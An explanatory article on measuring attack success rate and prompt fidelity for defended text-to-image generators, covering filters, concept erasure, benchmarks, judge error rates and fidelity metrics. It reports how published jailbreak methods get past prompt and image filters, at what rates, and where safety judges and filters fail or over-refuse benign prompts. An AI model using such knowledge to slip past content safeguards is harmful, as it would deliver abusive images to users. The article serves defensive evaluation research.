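# Attack success rate and prompt fidelity in tests of defended image generators

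## What a defence does to an image generator, and the two ways it can fail

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train such models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography and gore. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models dating from 2022, learned from more than two billion image-caption pairs. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's developers kept the images that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate.

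A defence is anything added to an image generator to keep harmful images from reaching users. It should also leave legitimate requests alone. Researchers measure how well it stops harmful images by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that deliver an image a judge rates as harmful. They measure its effect on legitimate requests by prompt fidelity, which is how closely an image matches its prompt. The base model is the generator without the defence, and the defended model is the generator with it.

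### From prompt to picture

Most published tests of defences use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it bit by bit until an image remains. Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The main idea is to run the process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because working on the pixels takes far more computation.

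Generation begins when a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into vectors, long lists of numbers that encode meaning. Stable Diffusion takes this encoder from CLIP, a model whose training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together. Prompts are limited to 75 tokens, and the software drops the rest. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022), in *DiffusionDB*, found a spike of user prompts at exactly that limit, so some people were asking for details that never reached the model. When such a detail is missing from the picture, the cause is the token limit and not a defence.

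The generator then fills a latent with random noise. At each step a network, the U-Net, predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler subtracts part of it. The prompt influences the prediction through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net, which compare each position in the latent with each token vector and add information from each token in proportion to the match. After perhaps fifty steps, a decoder converts the cleaned latent into pixels in a single pass.

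The U-Net usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

guided noise = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, prompt) − ε(z))

Here z is the current latent, ε is the predicted noise, and s (usually no more than 20) sets how strongly the text steers the image. Because the starting noise differs from run to run, one prompt produces a distribution of images. A defence changes that distribution for some or all prompts.

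### Where each defence acts

A prompt filter runs before anything else. It can be a word list, a trained classifier or a large language model, and it either passes or blocks the prompt. If it wrongly blocks a prompt from a benign user (someone whose request the policy allows), that user gets a refusal instead of a picture.

A prompt rewriter also works on the text, but it substitutes a safer version and lets generation go ahead. In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) ran four rewriters on 3,000 ordinary photo captions and counted how many came through unchanged. Their own method, SPOT, left 97.7% unchanged and VALOR 92.4%, compared with 54.9% for IPR and 25.9% for POSI. Rewording a caption may not change the picture much, so these figures give only an upper limit on how often rewriting does damage. When the rewording does matter, the user gets a competent image of something slightly different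 from the request.

A defence can also change the text encoder. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers freeze the U-Net and retrain the encoder on pairs of unsafe and safe captions until the vectors for an unsafe prompt land near those of its safe counterpart. But every prompt passes through the same encoder, so the vectors for benign prompts can shift too. The resulting errors are easy to overlook because the images look normal at a glance. In one of the paper's examples, the bird looks fine but lacks the yellow beak that the prompt specified, and in another the vases have the wrong colours and there are the wrong number of them.

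Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The category overlaps with the last one. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts erasure methods by the part of the model they train. Most of the methods it lists fine-tune the U-Net, and one fine-tunes the text encoder. UCE, for instance, edits the U-Net's projection layers so that "nudity" has the effect of an empty string. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) warns of over-erasure, in which related concepts, or harmless ones that tend to occur in the same images, disappear along with the target. The user again gets a normal-looking picture with something missing, or a visibly different one if the lost concept was the subject.

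Cleaning the training data is a blunter way to achieve the same goal. Chen and colleagues cite GLIDE, an early OpenAI generator whose developers removed every image containing people. After that, the model was unlikely to produce a portrait even when the request was benign.

Guidance during denoising leaves the weights alone and changes the sampling formula. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third prediction at each step, conditioned on a fixed list of unwanted things such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". It then subtracts a safety term γ:

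guided noise = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, prompt) − ε(z) − γ)

The term γ points from the unprompted prediction towards the unwanted one, so subtracting it pushes the image away from the unwanted content. A threshold restricts the push to elements of the latent where the prompt seems to be leading towards that content. A warm-up period delays the push so that the overall composition can settle first. Of the method's four settings, the weak one delays the push by 15 steps and the maximum one applies it from the start. On prompts that led to nudity, the medium setting tended to produce something like a bikini, and the stronger ones progressively more cloth, up to a dress, as intended. A misfire also changes the picture, and a benign prompt for a museum display of swords is an obvious candidate because "weapons" is on the list.

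The image filter runs last, after the image is decoded. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a built-in safety checker that turns flagged images black. On the public chat server where Wang and colleagues collected their data, the filter blurred images instead, and they still found unsafe images that it had missed. For a benign user, a false alarm amounts to a refusal. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the false positive rate of such safety mechanisms ran as high as 99%, a worst case that doesn't indicate typical behaviour. The paper's alternative is to locate the offending region and edit only that, so a false alarm would affect only part of the picture.

 

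Some of these misfires are easier for a tester to count than others. A refusal or a black rectangle is obvious. The tester can notice a changed picture by comparing it with the base model's output, but can find an omission only by checking the image against each detail of the prompt.

### Harmful image delivered, benign request spoiled

In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues treat the system as a prompt checker, a diffusion model and an image checker in sequence. A picture reaches the user only if the first checker passes the prompt and the second passes the image. The first failure occurs when a harmful image reaches the user. The second occurs when a benign request ends in a refusal or in a picture that serves the user worse than the base model's would have. Base models also get counts and colours wrong, so only the extra loss is due to the defence.

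Their results for prompt filters show how far the two failures can come apart. They tested each filter on prompts with prohibited intent and on 10,000 benign prompts from real users:

| Prompt filter | Prohibited prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Simple word list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
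| Llama-Guard-3 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o is the best filter here if judged only by the middle column, but it would turn away more than half of the legitimate users. Llama-Guard-3 flagged nothing in this test, so it turned away no legitimate users.

At the safe extreme, a generator returns a grey square for every prompt. No attack can get a harmful image out of it, so its ASR is zero, but it is useless. A test that counted only refusals of benign prompts would not detect this failure, because the generator never refuses. Someone would have to compare the images with the prompts to find it.

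Schramowski and colleagues say that strong enough settings of their defence can reduce inappropriate content to zero, but that doing so probably conflicts with their aim of changing the image as little as possible. In their main test, automatic classifiers flagged 39% of images from the base model, 29% at the defence's weak setting and 9% at its maximum setting.

Does safety have to cost anything on benign prompts? Lee and colleagues prove a simple inequality that bears on this. Give every image an unsafety score between 0 and 1, and let u be the average score for a given prompt. Measure how far the defence has moved that prompt's distribution of images by total variation (TV), the largest difference in probability that the two models assign to any set of images. Then:

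u(defended) ≥ u(base) − TV

If the base model averages 0.5 on some prompt and the target is 0.1, the defence must move the distribution by at least 0.4. If the average is already 0.02, the required movement is zero. The inequality therefore requires a change on risky prompts but none on safe ones. The grey square moves every prompt's distribution by nearly the maximum of 1, whether or not there was any risk to remove. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of existing methods, those that cut harmful output more also tended to move further from the base model on benign captions. That pattern reflects how selective current methods are, and the inequality does not rule out better ones.

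### The prompts that testers use

Testing for both failures requires benign, harmful and adversarial prompts. Harmful prompts ask for forbidden images or tend to produce them. Adversarial prompts are written or altered to obtain a forbidden image despite the defence, and testers often make them by applying a published attack method to harmful prompts.

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with SLD, is the standard source of harmful prompts. It contains 4,703 user-written prompts in seven categories, from hate to illegal activity. They gathered the prompts by searching a public gallery of generated images for 26 keywords, and only 1.5% of the prompts count as toxic by an automatic measure. Yet when Chen and colleagues had experts label images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from these prompts, 41% were unsafe, compared with 23% for a set of openly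 offensive prompts from the forum 4chan. Jin and colleagues had people relabel the I2P prompts and found that 36.3% were safe or irrelevant, so a harmless image from one of those prompts is not evidence that a defence worked.

DiffusionDB, by Wang and colleagues, holds 1.8 million unique prompts and 14 million images from the public Stable Diffusion chat server. It includes some unsafe material, so testers have to filter it before using it as a benign set, as Jin and colleagues did for their 10,000 benign prompts.

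For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues paid online workers to write five independent descriptions of each everyday photograph. They told the workers to leave out unimportant details and not to give people proper names, so the captions are plain. A typical one is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." Nine of the twelve safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues surveyed used COCO to check performance on harmless prompts. DiffusionDB prompts, by contrast, are full of artists' names and style phrases such as "highly detailed", so a defence could make a generator worse at handling them without affecting its COCO score.

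### Old generators, newer generators

Much of the published evidence concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which are old models. Researchers keep using them because the weights are open and they can compare their results directly with earlier ones on the same model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates which generators 22 earlier defences cover. Nineteen cover Stable Diffusion 1, eight cover version 2, five cover SDXL (a larger successor), five cover FLUX, and one covers Stable Diffusion 3. These counts may overstate how widely the defences were tested, because the table includes any model that a method's official code supports, whether or not the original paper tested it.

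Defences are being tested on a wider range of generators. Lee and colleagues test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL. Li and colleagues add Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which use flow matching. In flow matching, the network predicts a direction from noise to image, whereas the older models predict the noise itself. *Obliviate* (2026) applies erasure to three autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Results from version 1 of Stable Diffusion don't automatically hold for these other models. Even Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a different text encoder and training data, so an encoder retrained for version 1.4 can't simply be reused in it.

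Commercial generators also combine several defences. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that refuse some requests before generation, a separate reasoning model that monitors input images and outputs, and a check of the finished image before the user sees it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards built on the same foundations, and OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6. Outside researchers can count refusals and harmful images from such a product, but they cannot switch off its defences, so they have no base model to compare it with.

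## Attack success rate and who decides that an image is harmful

An attacker who rewords a prompt to get it past a filter may also remove the harmful request, so that the generator draws something harmless. Attack success rate (ASR) should not count these cases as successes. Testers therefore have to define success and choose a judge, which is the classifier, model or person that decides whether an image is harmful.

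### The definition of a successful attack

In JailbreakDiffBench, Jin and colleagues formally define a successful attack. The adversarial prompt and its image must get past the two filters, and the image must contain prohibited content. The judge must then rate the image as harmful. The image must also match the original prohibited prompt, which may read quite differently from the adversarial one.

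The equation in Jin and colleagues' supplementary material, which they use to calculate the rate, is shorter:

ASR = Σ F(p) · G(image) · J(image) / N

The sum runs over all N adversarial prompts. F is 1 if the prompt passes the prompt filter, G is 1 if the image passes the image filter, and J is 1 if the judge rates the image as harmful. Each is otherwise 0, and an attempt counts as a success only if all three are 1. The equation has no term for matching the original prompt.

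Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a bloody street fight. The adversarial prompt passes the text filter, but the generator produces a nude figure and no fight. The image filter misses the nudity and the judge rates it as harmful, so the attack counts as a success in the equation. The attack failed under the formal definition because the attacker didn't get the fight.

A company that wants to keep harmful images away from its users should count the nude figure as a successful attack, whatever the attacker intended. Someone comparing attack methods has good reason to leave it out, because a method that produces unpredictable harmful images gives an attacker little control. The benchmark reports how often images match the prohibited prompts, but as a separate average, so readers can't tell how many of the harmful images also matched their prompts.

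Other testers have the judge check whether the image contains the specific risky content requested. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a note for each of its 6,432 prompts describing what makes the image risky, such as a masked person looting jewellery. The judge, a small multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images), receives the note and decides whether the image contains that particular thing. If not, the image counts as safe. This judge would count the nude figure as safe, so a platform that relied on it would miss that kind of failure.

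The JailbreakDiffBench judge, GPT-4o, receives only the image and a list of unsafe categories. This broad list includes sexually suggestive imagery and, under disinformation, images that refer to political figures or famous individuals, so a flattering portrait of a president could count as a successful attack.

### Getting past the filters and getting a harmful image

The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass every filter, whatever the image shows. Human-verified ASR is stricter than ASR because people also have to agree that the image is harmful. Jin and colleagues reported all three for five published attack methods, starting from 400 prohibited prompts. They left out copyright because annotators would have had trouble checking the judge's decisions on it. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, and a classifier called Multihead Detector filtered the images. These are the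 results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | Bypass rate | ASR | Human-verified ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| MMA | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% |

For PGJ, 207 of the 400 prompts got through both filters. GPT-4o rated 23 of the resulting images as harmful, and the annotators agreed on 22. PGJ's bypass rate of about half is seven times SneakyPrompt's, but it overstates how often PGJ produces harmful images. SneakyPrompt has a slightly higher ASR because GPT-4o rated every SneakyPrompt image that passed the filters as harmful.

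Across the seven generators that Jin and colleagues tabulate, PGJ's bypass rate stays between 49.75% and 52.25%, while its ASR ranges from 1.75% on HunyuanDiT to 6.00% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The bypass rate probably varies so little because the prompt filter does most of the blocking, and it acts before there is an image. This also makes the bypass rate useless for testing concept erasure, because a generator that had completely lost the ability to draw harmful content could still have the same bypass rate.

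Human-verified ASR can miss harmful images because it counts an image only if both GPT-4o and the human annotators rate it as harmful. Five annotators label each image and the majority decides; if there is no majority, they discuss the image. They can remove GPT-4o's false positives but can't add harmful images it missed, so human-verified ASR can never exceed ordinary ASR. In a separate test by the same team, GPT-4o missed about 14% of harmful images, so the figures in the last column may be somewhat too low. To correct for this, annotators would also have to label a sample of the images that GPT-4o rated as safe.

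### What the rate is a share of

The attack success rate also depends on which prompts are in the denominator. For I2P, these include the 36.3% that Jin and colleagues' annotators considered safe or irrelevant. Another 35.1% concerned copyrighted material, for which the original labels had no category. The annotators classed only 2.6% as sexual, compared with 17.7% in the original labels.

If the safe or irrelevant prompts never led to a harmful image, the ASR on I2P could not exceed 63.7%. A reported ASR of 10% would then mean that 15.7% of the prohibited prompts had succeeded. This correction is inexact because innocent wording can still produce a harmful image. Chen and colleagues found that 41% of images from I2P were unsafe, but only 28.6% of the prompts fall into the prohibited categories other than copyright. Unless the two teams had different standards, some of those unsafe images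 came from prompts that the annotators considered harmless.

Checking what the base model does with each prompt is safer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran their candidate prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those whose images lacked the intended risky content. In their comparison of datasets, 74% of images from the resulting prompts were risky, versus 32% for I2P.

Using two models to select the prompts favours high success rates on those models. The paper concludes that more capable generators carry more risk, partly because 92% of the prompts succeed on Stable Diffusion 3 and only 79% on version 1.4. The selection may explain some of that gap but not all of it, because 90% of the prompts succeed on HiDream, which wasn't used to select them.

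In tests of language models, harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful raise the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. The judge in such a test usually decides whether the model complied with the request, so a harmless prompt is an easy success for the attacker. In tests of image generators, these prompts usually lower the rate because the judge decides whether the picture is harmful.

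#### Images or prompts

Testers can generate several images per prompt, and then they have to choose what to count. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of being harmful. The per-image ASR is 10%. If a prompt counts as a success when at least one of its four images is harmful, the rate is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues generate two images per prompt and count a success if either is risky, which would turn the same 10% per-image rate into 19%. Both ways of counting are valid, but a per-prompt rate shouldn't be compared with another paper's per-image rate. The per-prompt rate is closer to what an attacker who can retry would experience.

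The 34% figure also holds only if every prompt carries the same risk. If one prompt in ten always gives a harmful image and the other nine never do, the per-prompt rate stays at 10% however many images the tester generates. Real prompt sets lie between these extremes, so converting between the per-image and per-prompt rates requires the results for each prompt.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a published comparison of two attacks on a language model, with reported ASRs of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 attempts at each prompt, while the second had a single scored attempt. With 392 attempts, a prompt with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also submitted unaltered harmful prompts to the language model Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted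 as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best attack on that model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain much of the apparent success of such attacks.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, tested image generators on 200 nudity prompts, first with the benchmark's own seed (the number that fixes the random starting noise) and then with 20 random seeds. For ESD, a well-known erasure method, the failure rate was 14.0% with the fixed seed (28 of 200 images) and 12.75% with the random seeds (510 of 4,000). Judging by these averages, the seed makes little difference.

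Then they tried 20 other seeds on each prompt that had passed with the fixed seed. Nudity appeared in 7% of the images for ESD, 25% for UCE and 55% for a method called FMN. The average hadn't shown this because a new seed also turns some failures into passes. A single image per prompt can therefore give a fair estimate of the per-image rate, but it doesn't show that any particular prompt is safe.

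Some papers count detections instead of images or prompts. *OrthoEraser* (2026) reports the number of exposed body parts that a detector finds in images generated from I2P prompts, so one image can add several to the total. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 646 detections and ESD has 121, a fall of 81%. But more than half of the 646 are feet, bellies and armpits. Without those three, the count falls by 89%, from 304 to 33. ESD looks better on the second count because it removes a smaller share of the body parts that hardly anyone would call harmful.

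### How much a small test can show

Even with a perfect judge, the result of a test is partly luck. Suppose a defence lets through no harmful images on 95 adversarial prompts. If its true ASR is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁹⁵, which drops to 5% when p is about 3%. So we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. On a service that receives a thousand similar attempts a day, a 3% rate would mean 30 harmful images daily. Lowering the bound to 1% would require a test of 299 prompts with no harmful images.

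The same caution applies to the comparison of attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. PGJ succeeded in 23 of 400 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 4% to 8.5%. SneakyPrompt succeeded in 28, which is compatible with about 5% to 10%. These ranges overlap so much that the results don't establish which attack is better. Both attacks started from the same 400 prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more informative, but the published totals don't allow that.

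Extra images from the same prompt add less information than images from new prompts. If all 20 images from a prompt tended to come out the same way, Komaei Koma and colleagues' 4,000 images would give little more information than 200. They repeated their main experiments ten times and report 510 plus or minus 10 failures for ESD. That range reflects variation between runs with the same 200 prompts, but not the variation that would come from choosing 200 others.

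### Attacks designed before the defence existed

The 3% bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. Testers often take their adversarial prompts from a published collection written to attack earlier systems. The developer of a new defence may have trained it on that collection, or at least chosen settings that do well on it. A real attacker can try prompts on the new defence and revise those that fail, which a test with a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure.

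In JailbreakDiffBench, for example, Ring-A-Bell has a bypass rate of only 0.5%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to random tokens in the attack's prompts, which a language model can easily spot. The result shows only that this filter stops prompts containing such tokens, and an attacker who knew about the filter would have no reason to keep them.

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that a keyword filter cut the average success rate of ordinary risky prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 79% to 12%, while a trained text classifier cut it to 17%. But the keyword filter was weaker against MMA, which often succeeded against it in several categories and did worse against the text classifier than any other attack they tried.

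Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, measured how often erased objects, such as airplanes, came back. The objects are harmless, but the question is the same. They used plain prompts first and then adversarial ones from Ring-A-Bell:

| Model | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no erasure | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
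| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The rates for ESD and Receler differ by 11.5 points with plain prompts and by more than 50 points with adversarial prompts. Receler's developers had trained it against adversarial prompts, which probably explains why its rate didn't rise. Its 14.8% is good evidence that it resists this attack, but weaker evidence that it resists attacks unlike those in its training. Weng and colleagues also tried inputs other than text. When the attacker had access to the model's weights, models defended without adversarial training produced the erased object more than 90% of the time in the setting that most favoured the attacker.

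Fixed prompt sets still let researchers compare two defences on the same material. An attacker who can adapt can also reuse the old prompts, so the result is a minimum for what such an attacker could achieve. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to publish a threat model with every ASR, specifying what counts as success, what the attackers are trying to obtain, and what they know and can do.

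### NudeNet, Q16 and multimodal judges

Papers usually test for nudity with NudeNet, a small detector that searches an image for body parts and gives each one it finds a confidence score. The tester decides which body parts count and how high the score must be, and these choices vary widely even among papers from the same year. Li and colleagues count any exposed body part with a score above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and a list that includes feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, so a man in swimming trunks can count as nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false positives at lower values. The papers' NudeNet results are therefore not comparable, even when the prompts are the same.

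Q16 covers a wider range of content. It uses CLIP to compare an image with two learned prompts, one for inappropriate content and one for acceptable content, but it misses most explicit pornography. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put Q16 behind Stable Diffusion 1.4 as an image filter, the success rate of prompts for explicit pornography fell only from 97.6% to 83.4%, while the rate for bloody content fell from 67.6% to 18.0%. Another CLIP-based image filter had the opposite weakness, with success rates of 17.2% for explicit pornography and 67.0% for bloody content. A test of a general defence that used either filter alone to judge images would miss most of one category of harm. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* avoids this by using NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for everything else.

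Multimodal models can judge images against a written policy and take context into account. *TEA* (2026) compared one such model, LlavaGuard, with NudeNet on the same images, which FLUX.1-dev had produced from MMA's adversarial prompts without any defence. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. Much of the gap comes from their definitions of harm, because LlavaGuard does not rate an image as unsafe just for showing exposed skin on a clothed person. An erasure method tested on FLUX.1-dev would start from an ASR of 68% with NudeNet and 12% with LlavaGuard. The paper uses NudeNet in its main experiments so that readers can compare the results with earlier work.

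Other researchers have begun to rely less on NudeNet. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) adds a multimodal judge because of NudeNet's false positives and possible biases. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a multimodal judge as its primary measure, alongside NudeNet with a threshold of 0.7 and limited to four body parts.

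*VisualErase* (2026) combines the two kinds. An image counts as nudity only if LlavaGuard answers yes to two questions with enough confidence. In addition, either the first answer must be especially confident or NudeNet's score must be at least 0.70. The researchers chose these thresholds using 83 human-labelled images. The rule found 15 of the 19 nude images and raised no false alarms on the other 64. Because the sample is so small, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 4.6%. The real rate could be even higher, because the researchers picked the thresholds to suit these same images.

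### From judge errors to a wrong ASR

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful images that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless images that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show how they determine the measured ASR, on average, when the true rate is α:

measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Jin and colleagues estimated both rates for several judges on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless images from ten generators, all with human labels. Suppose a defence cuts the true ASR from 50% to 10%. With their estimates, the formula gives:

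| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured at true 50% | Measured at true 10% | Measured at true 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 40.95% | 6.35% | 23.6% | 9.8% | 6.35% |
| GPT-4o | 86.43% | 2.90% | 44.7% | 11.3% | 2.9% |

The defence lowers the true attack success rate by 40 percentage points. The measured fall is about 33 points with GPT-4o as the judge and about 14 with Q16. The measured change equals the true change multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for Q16. A poor judge therefore makes a good defence look weaker than it is, and also makes the undefended model look safer.

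Q16's 9.8% is close to the true 10% only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Out of 1,000 images, 100 of them harmful, Q16 would catch 41 of the harmful ones and miss 59. It would also flag 57 of the 900 harmless images, for a total of 98 flagged. A tester who studied the flagged images to learn how the attacks worked would find that most of them were harmless.

The last column shows that the attack success rate measured with Q16 is above 6% even when no attack succeeds. This matters for strong defences, because two that score 7% and 8% with this judge could both be close to perfect, and the difference between them could be noise.

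In principle, a tester can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In Jin and colleagues' test, LlavaGuard flagged 44.9% of harmful images and 4.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, the 11.5% it measured on FLUX.1-dev would correspond to a true rate of about 18%, which is well above LlavaGuard's figure but closer to it than to NudeNet's 67.9%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it applies error rates from a test with many kinds of harm to a single kind. It also magnifies sampling error. With Q16, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes almost three points in the corrected rate.

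#### Error rates do not travel well

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new images. In *T2ISafety* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues tested this by running judges on several collections of images. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of harmful images it catches with the share of the images it flags that are harmful. A perfect judge scores 1. Multihead Detector scored 0.94 on its own developers' test set, 0.50 on a second collection and 0.18 on a third, which consists of real photographs. Their own judge, ImageGuard, which they trained on a large set of images labelled by people, was more consistent, scoring about 0.7 on all three collections.

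GPT-4o's results vary as well. It had an F1 of 0.91 in JailbreakDiffBench, but between 0.52 and 0.63 on the three collections in *T2ISafety*. One reason may be the definition of harm. In JailbreakDiffBench, GPT-4o's instructions repeat the category descriptions that the annotators used, except for copyright. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 4% of the harmful images in the same test, which may be partly because it applies its own policy on what is harmful.

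GPT-4o's error rates may change even within JailbreakDiffBench. When PGJ attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 185 harmless images got through the filters. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, GPT-4o should have wrongly flagged about five of them, but the annotators overturned only one of its decisions. They also overturned one for DACA, where the expected number is slightly higher. Perhaps these images were easier to judge than those in the earlier test, or the annotators were more inclined to agree with an existing flag.

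The judge's errors become a serious problem when their rates differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

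A base model and its defended version are such a pair, because a defence changes the kind of image that the judge has to assess. *VisualErase* sets its thresholds to avoid counting skin-coloured or censored images as recovered nudity. *TEA* shows FLUX.1-dev images that NudeNet still counts as successful attacks after erasure, and describes them as false positives. In both cases the NudeNet score understates how well the defence works.

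A low score can also make a defence look better than it is, as it would with the grey square. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* warns that a low flag rate doesn't show that any relevant part of the scene remains.

### When the judge is part of the defence

If the classifier that filters the images also serves as the judge, with the same threshold, the measured ASR is 0% for every attack, even if the classifier misses many harmful images. An image reaches the user only if the classifier rates it as safe, and counts as a successful attack only if the same classifier rates it as harmful. In the equation for ASR, J is always 1 − G, so G · J is always zero.

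The problem is less obvious when the judge helps train the defence. Komaei Koma and colleagues use NudeNet to find the starting noise from which a partly erased model still produces nudity, and they concentrate the training there. This can teach the model to make nude images that NudeNet misses, which is easier than learning not to make them. If NudeNet were also the judge, the two outcomes would look the same. They therefore evaluate with another classifier, Open-NSFW2. By that measure, their method cut ESD's failures over 20 seeds from 510 to 201.

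A different classifier may still share some blind spots with the first. JailbreakDiffBench uses GPT-4o-mini as its prompt filter and GPT-4o as its judge, two related models from the same company. Because one checks the prompt and the other checks the image, the overlap is much weaker than when a classifier judges itself. But if both models considered some kind of content harmless, prompts for it would pass the filter and the resulting images would count as safe.

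Attackers can create the same circularity. Some methods generate many candidates and keep the one that a scoring model rates as most harmful. If that model is also the judge, the method will tend to select the judge's false positives. In their language-model experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that selecting with a separate scorer instead of the judge lowered ASR only modestly. However, the two models shared a training method and a data source, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

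Human labels are the best protection against these problems, as long as the annotators see a sample of all the images and not just the flagged ones. Komaei Koma and colleagues had people assess 2,000 images for each of ten methods and report that the results closely matched the automatic judge's.

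## Prompt fidelity and what the image is compared with

A defended model can answer a benign prompt with a harmless, attractive image that leaves out half of the request. Whether a test detects the omission depends on what the tester compares the image with: the prompt, a collection of other images, or the picture the base model would have produced.

Prompt fidelity is how closely an image matches a text. An image is faithful to "two brown dogs on a red sofa" if it shows two dogs, both brown, on a sofa that is red. The dogs can be badly drawn as long as they are recognisable. An alignment score is an automatic estimate of fidelity. The most common one, CLIPScore, is the cosine similarity of CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, usually multiplied by 100. The loss of fidelity from a defence is the drop between the base model and the defended model on the same prompts.

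### Image quality and sameness

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A network called Inception turns each image into a vector of features, and the tester calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors in each set. Then:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

In the FID formula, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID usually compares the generated images with a set of real photographs, and a low score then means that the generated images, as a group, resemble photographs. The formula doesn't involve the prompts, so if a tester shuffled 1,000 good images among their prompts, FID would stay the same but prompt fidelity would fall sharply.

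LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two individual images, A and B. An image-recognition network computes features φ at several layers l and at every position in the image:

LPIPS(A, B) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖φ_l(A)_{h,w} − φ_l(B)_{h,w}‖²

Here the features are already scaled, and H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so identical images score 0. To test a defence, one can give the base and defended models the same prompt and seed, then use LPIPS to compare their images. If the prompt asked for two dogs and the base model drew three, a defended model that reproduced that image exactly would score 0, while one that corrected the number of dogs would score worse.

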